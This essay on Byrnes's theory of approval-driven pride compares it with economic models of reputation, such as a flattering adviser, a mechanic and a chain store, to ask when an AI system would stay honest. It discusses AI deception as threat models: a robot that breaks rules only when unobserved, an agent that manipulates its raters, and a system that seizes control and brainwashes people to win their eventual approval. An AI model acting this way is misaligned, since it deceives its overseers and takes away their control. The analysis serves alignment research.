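An eighteen-year-old decides to become a doctor, which will take fifteen years, and signs up for a chemistry class. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, argues that something has to make the class attractive now, and thinks it is nearly always Approval Reward. The student tells people about the plan, or imagines telling them, and feels proud. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, the choice looks like extreme patience, because the discount factor γ would have to be about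 0.99987 per day for a reward fifteen years away to keep even half its weight. Byrnes argues that the discount factor is irrelevant here because the student has never been a doctor, so the brain has no past reward for being one to trace back to chemistry classes.

His second example is a person who saves money for three months to buy a car. Byrnes thinks the saver is probably enjoying it already, although it looks like accepting something unpleasant now for a later benefit. Going without things is unpleasant, but taking pride in the plan and telling friends about their progress are pleasant enough to outweigh that.

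If this is right, short-sighted rewards can drive a far-sighted plan. The plan covers fifteen years, but the reward for each step comes within a second or so. Farquhar and colleagues propose training AI in a similar way, by including an overseer's forecast of later usefulness in the reward for the present step. In the student's case, the overseer is an imagined audience. An adviser who tells the founder about the missing customers need not be trying to earn the founder's gratitude next spring, because the adviser can feel proud while saying it.

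As a result, people rarely stick to long plans that nobody admires. Byrnes's example is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. He reports that people who are new to the idea tend to assume the donor really wants the salary and perks. He thinks the practice became more common once there was a community that admired it.

The word "nearly" is the weak point in Byrnes's claim. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes do a thing purely as a means to an end, such as climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater. Someone saving for a car may likewise be motivated by picturing the car. To find out how often approval is the motive, researchers would have to compare plans that people can tell their friends about with equally useful plans that they must keep secret, and Byrnes cites no such study.

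### The rival account: status as a hidden strategy

In a better-known theory, people are more calculating. In *The Folly of Fools* (2011), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that evolution favoured self-deception because people who believe their own stories deceive others more convincingly. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson applied similar ideas to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In the strong version that Byrnes argues against, people generally act to maximize their future prestige and hide this from themselves. The human-like adviser would then be calculating without knowing it, and its feeling of integrity would help hide the calculation.

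The two accounts give different reasons why someone might bring Zoe good news. On the strategic account, the person expects that Zoe will be happy and will therefore think more of them in future. On Byrnes's account, the thought that Zoe will be happy already feels good, and her higher opinion of them is a side effect.

Byrnes's main objection to the strategic account is that genes could not build the kind of mind it describes. He compares genes to the code that trains an image classifier from scratch on whatever pictures its users supply. A programmer couldn't edit that code to make the finished classifier confused about the tyres of one model of car and nothing else, because the code contains nothing about tyres. Similarly, genes that set up a learning system cannot make people confused about one particular motive. Byrnes thinks "status" is too abstract to be an innate goal for the same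 reason.

Byrnes also denies that people's ignorance of their motives needs a special explanation. Simler and Hanson ask why we don't know what laughter is for when we know why we flinch. Byrnes answers that the purpose of laughter is harder to work out. He also points to cases where pride and status conflict. Some people stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone they know to scorn them for it, and some care what a cartoon character would think of them.

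There is still a good case for the strategic account. Byrnes regards the pursuit of prestige as a real motive and sometimes a very important one. He also relies on people's reports that they aren't trying to impress anyone, but even sincere reports may be weak evidence, since Byrnes studies the desire for approval and still took years to notice it in his rereading of his own blog posts.

The strategic account may also be right about why the desire for approval evolved but wrong about what motivates people. Being liked brings allies, which could explain why the desire spread. Byrnes argues that evolution would build in this desire rather than rely on planning because people plan badly. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves, even though they know the lasting harm it can do. Likewise, a person who enjoys approval for its own sake will keep allies that a lazy strategist would lose.

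Byrnes calls the disagreement minor, since both accounts predict much the same behaviour in ordinary life. Their predictions differ when approval no longer brings any advantage. A hidden strategist should stop behaving well once certain that nobody will find out, whereas someone with Approval Reward should still feel some reluctance to misbehave. Brennan's restroom figures fit both accounts, because either can explain why more people wash their hands in company, and those who wash alone might do so out of pride or just because they dislike germs.

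### Seeming honest and being honest

Byrnes doubts that an innate desire for approval reliably makes people honest, because "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. Suppose the adviser has a mentor, Hugh, who values honesty and whose opinion matters a great deal to the adviser. Hugh sometimes approves when the adviser has been honest and sometimes when the adviser has only looked honest, but in every case the adviser has made a good impression. The brain also constantly predicts what will happen next, and Hugh's reaction comes next, while the truth about a business plan may not come out for a year, if ever.

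The same problem arises when a machine's reward depends only on what an observer sees. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following the rules, but not to mind breaking them when nobody is watching.

To explain how people come to take pride in honesty itself, Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, starts from an idea of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, as analysed by fellow researcher Abram Demski in 2018. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a human will manipulate the human if it can. But if the agent asks the human, as they are now, to rate each plan before carrying it out, a plan to manipulate them gets a low rating, because people don't want to be manipulated, and the agent drops it.

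In Byrnes's account of human pride, a man called Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty, and Alex sees a way to trick Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but Alex has to decide now, when he imagines Hugh finding the plan appalling. So the plan feels bad to Alex. He may go through with it anyway if he has other strong reasons, but his wish for Hugh's good opinion counts against deceiving him.

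That doesn't explain why Alex's inner judge would care more about honesty than about appearances. Byrnes distinguishes two routes to pride. In the "person-first" route, Alex starts by admiring someone and adopts whatever seems to please them, which brings back the problem of making a good impression. In the "desire-first" route, he starts with something he enjoys. A man who loves wine finds other wine lovers exciting, comes to admire them, and becomes proud of being a connoisseur himself. Similarly, someone who hates being confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in being one of them. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way.

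He would like to give future AI systems a motive of this kind, though he admits he may like the idea because it is familiar. He calls the mechanism convoluted and says he has not worked out all its details. One reader pointed out that nothing corrects an imagined judge whose standards have drifted away from what is actually good. Another offered a single anecdote that describes this failure. This reader said they had been "pathologically selfless" until they deliberately replaced the people in their head with a fictional character of their own design, after which they began to feel proud of acting in their own interest.

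### When nobody could catch a lie

This leaves open whether pride in honesty would survive in someone powerful enough to lie without risk. In notes published in July 2026, Byrnes debates the question with himself, arguing both a pessimistic and an optimistic side.

The pessimist argues that Approval Reward makes people of roughly equal power cooperate because they can catch and shame each other, but that it will not make a far more powerful AI treat people well. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because he could be caught, however unlikely that is. A vastly more capable AI could devise lies whose discovery was not even conceivable, so it would not be deterred in this way.

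The optimist replies that pride is not a plan to obtain anything, so people who want to be worthy of Jesus or a cartoon hero have no reason to brainwash that figure into approving of them. The pessimist answers that pride needs contact with reality, since people go astray in isolation or when they hold unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that engineers might be able to find out why people need real approval now and then, and build a system that doesn't need it.

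The optimist then reconsiders the temptation to lie. Byrnes dreads exposure even when the listener would hardly mind the lie. Yet he is willing to disagree with people in public, even when he knows they will think less of him, if he is confident he is right. So he seems to be protecting his idea of himself as honest and correct, and other people's opinions matter less than the first description suggested. The optimist also insists that fear of exposure is different from kindness. A ruthless system with only that fear would wait until it had a plan that could not fail.

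Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. The evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of one man's introspection and a debatable judgment about one statesman.

Another of his examples supports the pessimist. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays anxious despite knowing that the spider cannot get out. Learned reactions outlast the beliefs that justify them, at least for a while. An honest person's reluctance to tell a perfectly safe lie might persist in the same way and fade after enough safe lies. Ordinary life cannot show whether it would, because no one has ever stayed certain for very long that they would go unpunished.

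People can also escape disapproval without behaving better. They can avoid thinking about the critic, decide that the critic is an enemy or doesn't matter, persuade themselves that the critic secretly approves, or find new friends. Power makes all of these easier. Byrnes notes that powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers, and that their importance makes everyone around them more eager to please.

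### Pleasing people now and pleasing them in the end

Byrnes believes that a ruthless system, meaning one that cares about a single outcome and nothing else, would be worse if that outcome were what people will eventually think rather than how they react next. Making a system care about people's eventual opinion is otherwise an obvious remedy if flattery comes from caring only about the next reaction.

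Byrnes imagines asking such a system how to make future AI safe. If it wants people to be pleased with its answer now, it will produce a plan that sounds convincing, whether or not it would work. Experts disagree about AI safety, so some must already believe in wrong plans, and a persuasive system could exploit this. If it wants people to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to influence anything that affects their future opinions, including the information they receive and the workings of their brains. He expects it to try to seize control and brainwash people into approving.

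The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the founder. An adviser who wants the founder's admiration for life has a reason to keep other advisers away, while one who wants only a pleasant hour doesn't care whom the founder talks to next week.

The argument depends on how much the system can control. An adviser who cannot hide the truth for long may do best by telling it, and formal models of reputation show when this is the case. Byrnes is concerned with systems that could decide what people ever find out. The argument is also about what a system wants, so it isn't a direct objection to OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which concerns the signals used in training.

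One reader replied that an AI could be ruthless and still harmless if it disliked risk. It would accept a modest but reliable reward for cooperating rather than gamble on a takeover. Byrnes answered that the offer works only while people control what the AI can get. And as long as people must approve plans they cannot check, an appealing plan may be less risky for the AI than a correct one. A cautious system might therefore leave people in charge and keep flattering them. The reader conceded that this was a flaw, though one that careful developers could probably avoid.

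Byrnes wants to mix outcome-directed goals with something like pride. He expects AI agents built on reinforcement learning to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models may have picked up similar habits from human text, but that is a separate question and depends on how developers train them.

### What brain scans and children show

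Brain imaging supports the idea that approval is rewarding. According to a review, *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, gaining a good reputation increases activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that also responds to money. In one study from the review, the striatum responded more when people shared a monetary gain with a close friend than with a stranger, and least when the partner was a computer. This fits Byrnes's claim that friends count most, although participants were sharing winnings rather than receiving praise.

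*Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* compared money and reputation as rewards in the same people. In one task they won larger or smaller sums at cards, and in another they learned which words others had supposedly chosen to describe them. People whose nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, responded more strongly to gains in their own reputation relative to gains in other people's used social media more.

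Even small signs of acceptance seem to have an effect. In *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement*, 38 adults played a ball-tossing game in a scanner, and the right ventral striatum was more active when the others threw them the ball more often. *Your smile won't affect me* found activity in the same region when people expected to see a smiling face and none when they expected money. That contrast deserves little weight, because the active spots were only two or three image points across and many other experiments have found a response to money.

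People differ in how strongly they respond, and the studies disagree about who responds most. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* found that people who said they enjoyed friendly, reciprocal relationships had stronger striatal activity while expecting a social reward. In the ball game, the effect was clearest in people who don't usually look forward to social rewards. These results may be compatible, since the first is about expecting a reward and the second is about getting one. People who expect little from others may be more pleasantly surprised when the ball arrives.

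None of these scans shows whether Byrnes's account or the strategic one is correct. Money strongly affects the striatum even though the desire for it is learned. The brain has learned that money leads to other things, and it could have learned the same about a good reputation. The striatum is also part of Byrnes's learning system, while the innate circuit he proposes would be mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the researchers did not look for it.

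The review reports that a good reputation did not raise striatal activity in people diagnosed with autism, and attributes this to insensitivity to social rewards. Byrnes suggests nearly the opposite cause, that many autistic people find eye contact and direct attention so intense that they learn to avoid them. He thinks they therefore have fewer of the experiences from which a desire for admiration grows. Measuring alertness during eye contact early in life could help decide between the two explanations.

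Byrnes also points to sociopaths, who he thinks have little or no Approval Reward. The psychologist Martha Stout wrote that the best clue to a sociopath is an appeal for pity. Byrnes's theory is that most people dislike being pitied because pity is not admiration, whereas someone who doesn't care about admiration can use pity freely to get favours. The evidence is a clinician's impression, to which Byrnes adds only that it fits two people he has known.

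Children begin to manage their reputations early. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello (2012) gave five-year-olds chances to share with or steal from another child, either alone or while a peer watched. The children shared more and stole less when watched. Chimpanzees in a comparable experiment behaved the same whether or not they were watched. Sara Valencia Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) found a simpler sensitivity to observers by the age of two. Toddlers played with a remote-controlled toy differently depending on whether an adult was watching and which results the adult had seemed to like.

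These findings count against the idea that concern for reputation begins as conscious long-term planning, since a two-year-old is unlikely to be planning years ahead. They count less against Trivers's account, in which the strategy comes from evolution and the child need not know about it. They also don't prove that the desire for approval is innate, because by the age of two a child has had thousands of chances to learn that a pleased adult is more likely to offer a hug or a biscuit. Byrnes thinks the desire appears too early and too reliably for learning to explain it, and that it persists too stubbornly when it brings people nothing. The experiments with children bear only on the first point.

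## When a patient flatterer tells the truth

The calculating adviser doesn't value honesty over flattery for its own sake, but will still tell the founder about the missing customers if hiding them would hurt the adviser more later. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when this happens, mostly in models of firms, experts and car mechanics.

### The price of a compliment

Suppose the adviser earns 10 points per meeting for praising the plan and 7 for being candid, where points stand for whatever the adviser wants from the founder. After each flattering meeting, the founder sees through the praise with probability q, and once that happens the adviser earns only 2 points at every later meeting. The discount factor γ here applies from one meeting to the next and describes the adviser's own patience, not the training of a model.

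Flattering once gains 3 points today. With probability q it costs 5 points at every later meeting, because the adviser gets 2 instead of 7. Added up and discounted, those losses come to 5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + …, which equals 5γ/(1 − γ). Candour therefore pays if

3 ≤ 5qγ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ ≥ 3 / (3 + 5q)

The threshold at which flattery becomes worthwhile is the same for a single lapse as for a career of flattering. An adviser who gets away with flattery faces the same choice next month, so if doing it once isn't worthwhile, making a habit of it isn't either.

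The discount factor γ can also represent the probability that each meeting is followed by another. An adviser who cares equally about every meeting then expects 1/(1 − γ) meetings in total. The last column of the table shows how long the relationship would have to be under this interpretation.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Lowest γ at which candour pays | Expected number of meetings |
|---|---|---|
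| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 61 |
| 0 | none below 1 | no number is enough |

With monthly meetings and a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery, the adviser would have to expect about five years with the founder for candour to be the better strategy. If discovery is impossible, flattery is better however patient the adviser is.

The same adviser can be candid about one flaw and flattering about another. At γ = 0.9, candour benefits the adviser only when the founder has at least a 7% chance of tracing a flaw back to the adviser's silence. The adviser will mention the missing customers, since the founder will probably notice when nobody buys. But if the founder is proud of a mediocre deal with a supplier and will never see a better one, the adviser will praise the deal.

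Late discovery also weakens the incentive to tell the truth. Suppose the founder has an even chance of finding out, but only in time for the twelfth meeting after the compliment. The adviser then gains from a single lapse unless γ is at least 0.86, compared with 0.55 when the founder finds out at once. Gossip strengthens the incentive. If the founder would warn nine other clients whom the adviser also sees every month, the adviser loses 50 points a month after discovery instead of 5, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery is enough to deter a lapse at γ = 0.86.

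The point values are invented, and experiments would have to measure how quickly real people tire of flattery, but the general form doesn't depend on these values. If flattery gains g points now, and discovery, which has probability q, loses L points at every later meeting, then candour does at least as well as flattery when the discount factor γ is at least g/(g + qL).

### When both people know which meeting is the last

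So far, another meeting has always been possible. Now suppose that the adviser retires after the twelfth and both people know it. At the twelfth meeting the adviser has no future to protect and will flatter. The founder can work this out and will give the praise no weight, which leaves the adviser with 2 points whatever happened earlier. The adviser therefore has nothing to lose by flattering at the eleventh meeting either, and the founder will ignore that praise too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, so a founder who knows exactly what kind of adviser this is never believes the praise.

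The game theorist Reinhard Selten described this unravelling in a story about a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. If a rival stays out, the store earns *a* points, where *a* is greater than 1, and the rival earns nothing. If the rival enters and the store gives way, the rival earns *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the store earns nothing. If the store starts a price war instead, it loses 1 point and the rival gets *b* − 1, which is also a loss. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, so it has no reason to fight the one before in order to impress the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so the store never fights, even though intuitively it should fight the early rivals to frighten off the later ones.

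*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that the result changes if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the store is an unusual one that enjoys price wars. An ordinary store can then gain by fighting, because giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. With *b* at one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep every rival out as long as more than ten towns remain.

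Such a tiny suspicion is enough because of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A rival enters only if the store seems at least as likely to give way as to fight. If the store then fights, the probability rivals assign to its enjoying fighting at least doubles, because a store of that type always fights and the rival had expected a fight no more than half the time. Ten doublings would raise a probability of one in a thousand above 1, which is impossible, so only about ten rivals can find it worthwhile to test the store.

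The same reasoning applies to a founder who ignores the adviser whenever flattery seems at least as likely as candour. Suppose the founder can tell afterwards whether each piece of advice was candid, and thinks there is a small chance that the adviser is incapable of flattery. Each time the adviser is candid when flattery seemed at least as likely, the founder's estimate of that chance at least doubles. A calculating adviser with many meetings ahead can therefore earn the founder's trust by imitating one who cannot flatter, but the imitation breaks down as the last meeting approaches. In Kreps and Wilson's example with a one-in-ten suspicion, the ordinary store starts to give way some of the time once only four towns remain.

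Impatience can also prevent the imitation. In the same model, an ordinary store gives way to the first rival if its discount factor is below 1/(1 + *a*). The adviser's formula gives the same threshold when 1 point is at stake now, *a* points are at stake in every later period, and discovery is certain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the unravelling to the assumption of common knowledge that everyone knows what the store will do when a rival enters, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In their model, rivals instead have a slight suspicion that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation then becomes more valuable, and worth a larger sacrifice, as the horizon lengthens and the discount factor rises. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the threat can still work even if every rival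 knows that the store is ordinary, as long as each is unsure what the others know.

These models explain why an adviser with no scruples might behave well for years, but the good behaviour depends on the founder's belief that some advisers have scruples. If everyone knew that all advisers were calculating and knew when each relationship would end, the advisers would have no scrupulous adviser to imitate. The founder also learns very little from the good behaviour, because both types give the same candid advice in the early meetings.

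### Saving trust for the right occasion

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain, and who can judge the adviser only by what they do. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This lets a friend earn trust without a binding contract, but it also gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend, giving sound advice while little is at stake and lying once the stakes are high enough.

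At γ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, flattery loses the adviser an expected 9.5 points in the future. An ordinary compliment gains only 3, so the adviser is candid month after month. Then the founder asks whether to put their savings into the company and offers the adviser a share of it. Praise is now worth 12 points more than candour, so the adviser praises the plan. A more patient adviser, with γ at 0.99, would expect to lose 49.5 points and would stay candid until praise gained more than that.

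Greater patience therefore makes lies rarer and more damaging. A short-sighted flatterer would have lied about small things, giving the founder a chance to notice. By the time the founder has to decide about the savings, the patient flatterer has an excellent record, so the founder has good reason to trust its advice.

One remedy is to judge an adviser only by past advice on decisions about as important as the current one. Founders can rarely do this, because most of them make few decisions that important, and the next one may be the last they get to make.

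### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

Sobel's enemy knows the truth and loses credibility when he lies. Real advisers are often wrong, which makes lies harder to detect. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with inside information about an asset, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Their information is imperfect, so a failed forecast may have been a lie or an honest mistake. An opportunist can therefore repeatedly move prices with misleading announcements "without ever being fully found out".

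Suppose that an honest adviser's forecasts come true 80% of the time, and that an opportunist, who lies only when it is especially profitable, is right 60% of the time. A founder who thinks the two types are equally likely sees a forecast fail. Failure is twice as likely from the opportunist (40% against 20%), so the founder's belief that the adviser is honest falls from one half to one third. Each later success multiplies the odds of honesty by 80/60, or 4/3. After three successes the belief is back up to 54%, so an opportunist can recover its reputation after a failed forecast and then lie again.

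The q in the adviser's formula is thus the chance that the founder concludes the adviser lied, which can be much lower than the chance that the plan fails. Businesses fail for many reasons, so if this one fails, the adviser can blame the economy and may even be right. An honest adviser who shared the founder's optimism would have looked the same to the founder. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti describe the same obstacle to honesty in *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models an AI system that reports its own confidence.

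Benabou and Laroque argue that when truthfulness is hard to check, restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed. These would reduce what insiders gain from a lie, without relying on anyone's reputation. The adviser's formula supports this approach. If praise earned 8 points instead of 10, the temptation would fall from 3 points to 1, and at q = 0.1 candour would be the better choice once γ reached 0.67 instead of 0.86.

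### How concern for reputation makes honest people lie

In all these models an honest adviser simply tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets the honest adviser be strategic too, and shows that she can then have a reason to lie, even if she cares only about good policy and has no wish to be liked. In Morris's example, a social scientist opposes racism but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for it. A racist would also oppose affirmative action, so if she gives her sincere opinion, the policy maker will suspect her of racism and discount her advice on everything else.

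In the model, an adviser gets a hint about which of two equally likely situations holds and reports it to a decision maker. The decision maker acts, everyone learns the truth, and the same people then face a new decision. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while a bad adviser always pushes in one direction.

Put the founder in the decision maker's place. Half of all advisers want the best for the founder, and the other half urge every founder to launch because founders enjoy hearing it. An adviser's judgment of a plan is right three-quarters of the time. Suppose that the good advisers report their judgment truthfully and the others always say "launch". Morris's updating rules then give the founder these beliefs:

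| Advice | Outcome | Founder's belief that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | either | 100% |
| "Launch" | the plan would succeed | 43% |
| "Launch" | the plan would fail | 20% |

The belief that the adviser is good started at 50%, and a correct "launch" lowers it slightly. This is because good advisers say "launch" about good plans only 75% of the time, while the others always say it. Saying "wait" proves that the adviser is good, even if the advice is wrong. An adviser who thinks the plan is excellent can therefore protect future influence by finding fault with it.

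If future decisions matter enough compared with the current one, advisers convey no information in the first meeting. Suppose that good advisers start to say "wait" about plans they like. Founders learn to read less into the word, so saying it falsely does less harm, and good advisers say it more readily. Founders also become more suspicious of "launch", so bad advisers gain less by saying it. In the end both types give advice that has nothing to do with the plan, which game theorists call babbling. Morris also gives an example that has no final period, where even a good adviser with unlimited patience may be unable to communicate.

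Founders might still gain overall from keeping track of advisers. Morris points out that the threat to their reputation can make bad advisers less biased, and that founders learn whom to trust. But good advisers also suppress information, and this loss can be larger or smaller than the gains. Babbling is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so founders lose the most information on the decisions that matter least.

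The result depends on the model's assumptions. Truth-telling could survive if advisers had perfect information, or could later prove what they had known, because founders could then treat every false report as proof of bad faith. It could also survive if good advisers enjoyed telling the truth for its own sake. And if bad advisers wanted the opposite of whatever was best for the founder, as in Sobel's model, an honest "launch" would not hurt an adviser's reputation.

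*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation. A founder who hears a harsh verdict therefore can't assume that the adviser gave it without regard for reputation.

### Telling people what they already expect

Advisers may care more about looking clever than about looking unbiased. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who want to be known as well informed and do not care what decisions people make on their advice. Such an expert's best chance of seeming accurate may be to ignore private information, even though the good impression that accurate forecasts make seems like a reason to report it.

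Suppose everybody thinks the founder's company has a 90% chance of success. The adviser notices a warning sign of a kind that points the right way 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success falls to

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

The warning has raised the chance of failure from 10% to 21%, which the founder would want to know. But success is still more likely, so an adviser who can say only "success" or "failure" will look well informed more often by predicting success. The adviser would report the warning only if the chance of success before it had been below 70%.

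Giving experts more messages to choose from doesn't solve the problem. An earlier draft of *Professional Advice* (1999) gives them one for every possible direction and strength of evidence, and finds that the most informative equilibrium uses at most two. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.) Experts can credibly convey which way their evidence points, but not how strongly, because anyone who wanted to seem well informed would exaggerate. Their forecasts are less precise than honest ones would be, and listeners learn slowly which experts are good.

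The adviser echoes the founder's optimism, which looks like sycophancy from the outside, but the adviser may not care whether the founder enjoys the meeting. The adviser wants the founder to judge the advice correct when the results come in, and agreeing with a widely held opinion is usually the safest way to achieve that. A gloomy founder would get gloomy advice for the same reason.

### The mechanic whom nobody hires

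Concern for reputation can destroy a relationship that would have worked without it. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the wish to look good in the current period eliminates all the gains from the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) explains the example in detail and identifies which other situations resemble it.

A car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair benefits both the motorist and the mechanic, and the wrong one harms both by a larger amount. The mechanic is inclined to be honest, so there is no problem with a single motorist. Now suppose many motorists come one after another. Each sees what the mechanic recommended in the past but not whether it was right, and suspects that the mechanic may be a crook who replaces every engine.

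Suppose motorists start with a 1% suspicion that a mechanic is a crook, and that the right repair earns them 1 point while the wrong one loses 2. A crook always recommends an engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time, so each engine recommendation doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. Motorists keep coming as long as the chance of a crook is below two-thirds. That chance is 56% after seven engine recommendations in a row and 72% after eight, so they would stop after the eighth.

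An honest mechanic who has recommended seven new engines in a row will lose the business by recommending an eighth, even if the next car really needs one. Recommending a tune-up instead would harm that motorist but prove that the mechanic isn't a crook, because crooks never recommend tune-ups. A patient mechanic will therefore recommend a tune-up whatever the car needs. The next motorist foresees this and stays away, so the mechanic never gets the chance to clear their name. Seven engine recommendations in a row are now enough to end the business, which creates the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies to shorter and shorter runs, so a sufficiently patient mechanic ends up earning close to nothing.

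Morris's adviser is under similar pressure to give the reassuring answer. Unlike the adviser's decision maker, the motorists can leave, and once they do, they learn nothing more. Ely and colleagues identify this optional participation as one essential ingredient of the problem. The other is that every action that would attract customers also risks looking bad. They show that the problem persists when there is a small chance the mechanic is incorruptible, but can disappear when that chance is large enough.

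A founder who has read about flattering advisers is in the same position as the motorists. Three months of praise may drive the founder away even when it is deserved, so the adviser invents a fault in the third month. But a founder who expects invented faults has no reason to consult the adviser.

Ely and Välimäki find that the loss is avoidable when all parties care about the long run. The motorists in the example come only once, so they have no reason to risk a bad repair to help later motorists learn about the mechanic. A founder who plans to consult the same adviser for years does have a reason to risk bad advice, because finding out that the adviser is honest will help in later meetings.

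Forgetting is a less reliable solution. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* changes the example so that motorists see only recent periods. The problem remains if they see many periods, partly because a stretch without customers makes later motorists stay away too. If they see few, the mechanic has no reason to mislead anyone, but only because the record is too short to change a motorist's decision.

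### A reputation for keeping one's word

The mechanic and Morris's adviser suffer because one answer looks bad. They would do better if people remembered whether the answer was true but not what it was. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) examine this kind of reputation in *A Reputation for Honesty* and find that it can greatly benefit whoever has it.

Their example is a firm whose costs vary from month to month. In a cheap month, the firm earns 1 point if it produces high quality and customers trust it. In an expensive month, it loses 1 point by producing high quality even if customers trust it, so it does best to produce low quality and earn nothing. If 70% of months are cheap, a firm that is known for high quality and has to supply it every month averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A firm whose announcements customers believe can say each month which quality it will produce, keep its word, and average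 0.7. A reputation for honesty is worth more than a reputation for always doing the same thing, because it lets the firm adapt to its costs.

The firm still has to get customers to believe it. They might think that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality. An honest firm then avoids the promise, so customers never see it kept and remain suspicious. The firm earns nothing, however patient it is. A well-meaning adviser who never dares to praise a good plan has the same problem.

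A little uncertainty about what the firm can do stops customers from treating every promise of high quality as proof of dishonesty. Suppose that in 1% of months only high quality is possible, perhaps because an inspector is present, and in another 1% only low quality is possible, perhaps because a worker is ill. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality. Whenever customers doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, their trust rises by at least a certain amount. As with the rivals of the chain store, this can happen only a limited number of times, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. With these figures, its average payoff is at least 0.67 in every equilibrium, close to the ideal of 0.7. The guarantee also holds for an opportunistic firm, since it can always copy the honest one.

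Advisers can benefit from this only where the founder can check what they say. A firm controls whether it keeps its promise, so a broken promise is strong evidence against it. An adviser who says "this company will succeed" may be honest and wrong, so a dishonest adviser can pass off a lie as a mistake, as the opportunists do in Benabou and Laroque's model. A statement like "I phoned five possible customers and none of them wanted it" is a better basis for a reputation, because the founder can phone them too.

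### When lasting esteem favours the truth

Patience alone does not make an adviser candid. A patient adviser has a reason to be candid when the founder is likely to learn the truth fairly soon and can tell a lie from a mistake, and when the adviser has more to gain from future dealings than from the most tempting single lie. Neither person should know for certain which meeting will be the last, unless the founder believes that the adviser may be honest by nature. Founders also have to reward accuracy rather than a particular verdict, because if they admire advisers who sound tough, a patient adviser will sound tough even about good plans.

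A founder can arrange some of these conditions by writing down each forecast and checking it later, asking for evidence along with the verdict, and comparing notes with the adviser's other clients. But they can't learn from records what would have happened to a plan they abandoned. Morris assumes that everyone eventually learns which advice was right, but people rarely learn whether advice to wait was right.

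It also matters who controls the record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a long-lived player who is either honest or opportunistic. The opportunist can erase an action from the record with little loss. It behaves well with positive probability until its good record is long enough, and can then get a higher payoff than steady good behaviour would bring. But if the player lives long enough, its overall payoff must be close to the worst that others can impose. When players can easily delete their failures, a clean record is weak evidence of honesty, and even a patient player gains almost nothing by building one.

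An adviser who can influence what the founder finds out will compare the points lost through candour with those lost through concealment. At γ = 0.95, permanent candour is worth 7/(1 − 0.95) = 140 points. If the adviser could reduce the chance of discovery to one in a thousand, for instance by keeping the founder away from other advisers, constant flattery would be worth 197. The adviser would therefore give up as many as 57 points for that concealment. At γ = 0.99, candour is worth 700 points and equally well-hidden flattery 928, so the more patient adviser would give up as many as 228.

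This supports Byrnes's worry about systems that want people's eventual approval and can control what people learn. More patience makes candour more attractive as long as the adviser can't change the chance of discovery. If the adviser can reduce that chance, more patience also makes it worth doing more to reduce it.

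## Behaviours that would tell the two kinds apart

The calculating adviser pays attention to circumstances that the short-sighted adviser ignores. An observer can therefore change one of these circumstances, keep the founder's plan the same, and see whether the adviser's praise changes.

### One change at a time

The predictions below follow from what each adviser wants. They assume that all three understand the new circumstance and that the calculating adviser benefits from the founder's favour at each meeting, as in the economists' models.

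| What changes | Short-sighted adviser | Human-like adviser | Calculating adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the last meeting | No change, because later meetings never counted | Little change, because pride and the founder's face matter as much as before | More flattery, because there are no later meetings to lose |
| The founder will not remember the meeting | No change, because today's reaction is the same | Slightly less careful, because it is harder to imagine the founder looking back | Flatters if praise brings any gain today, because the founder cannot hold it against them later |
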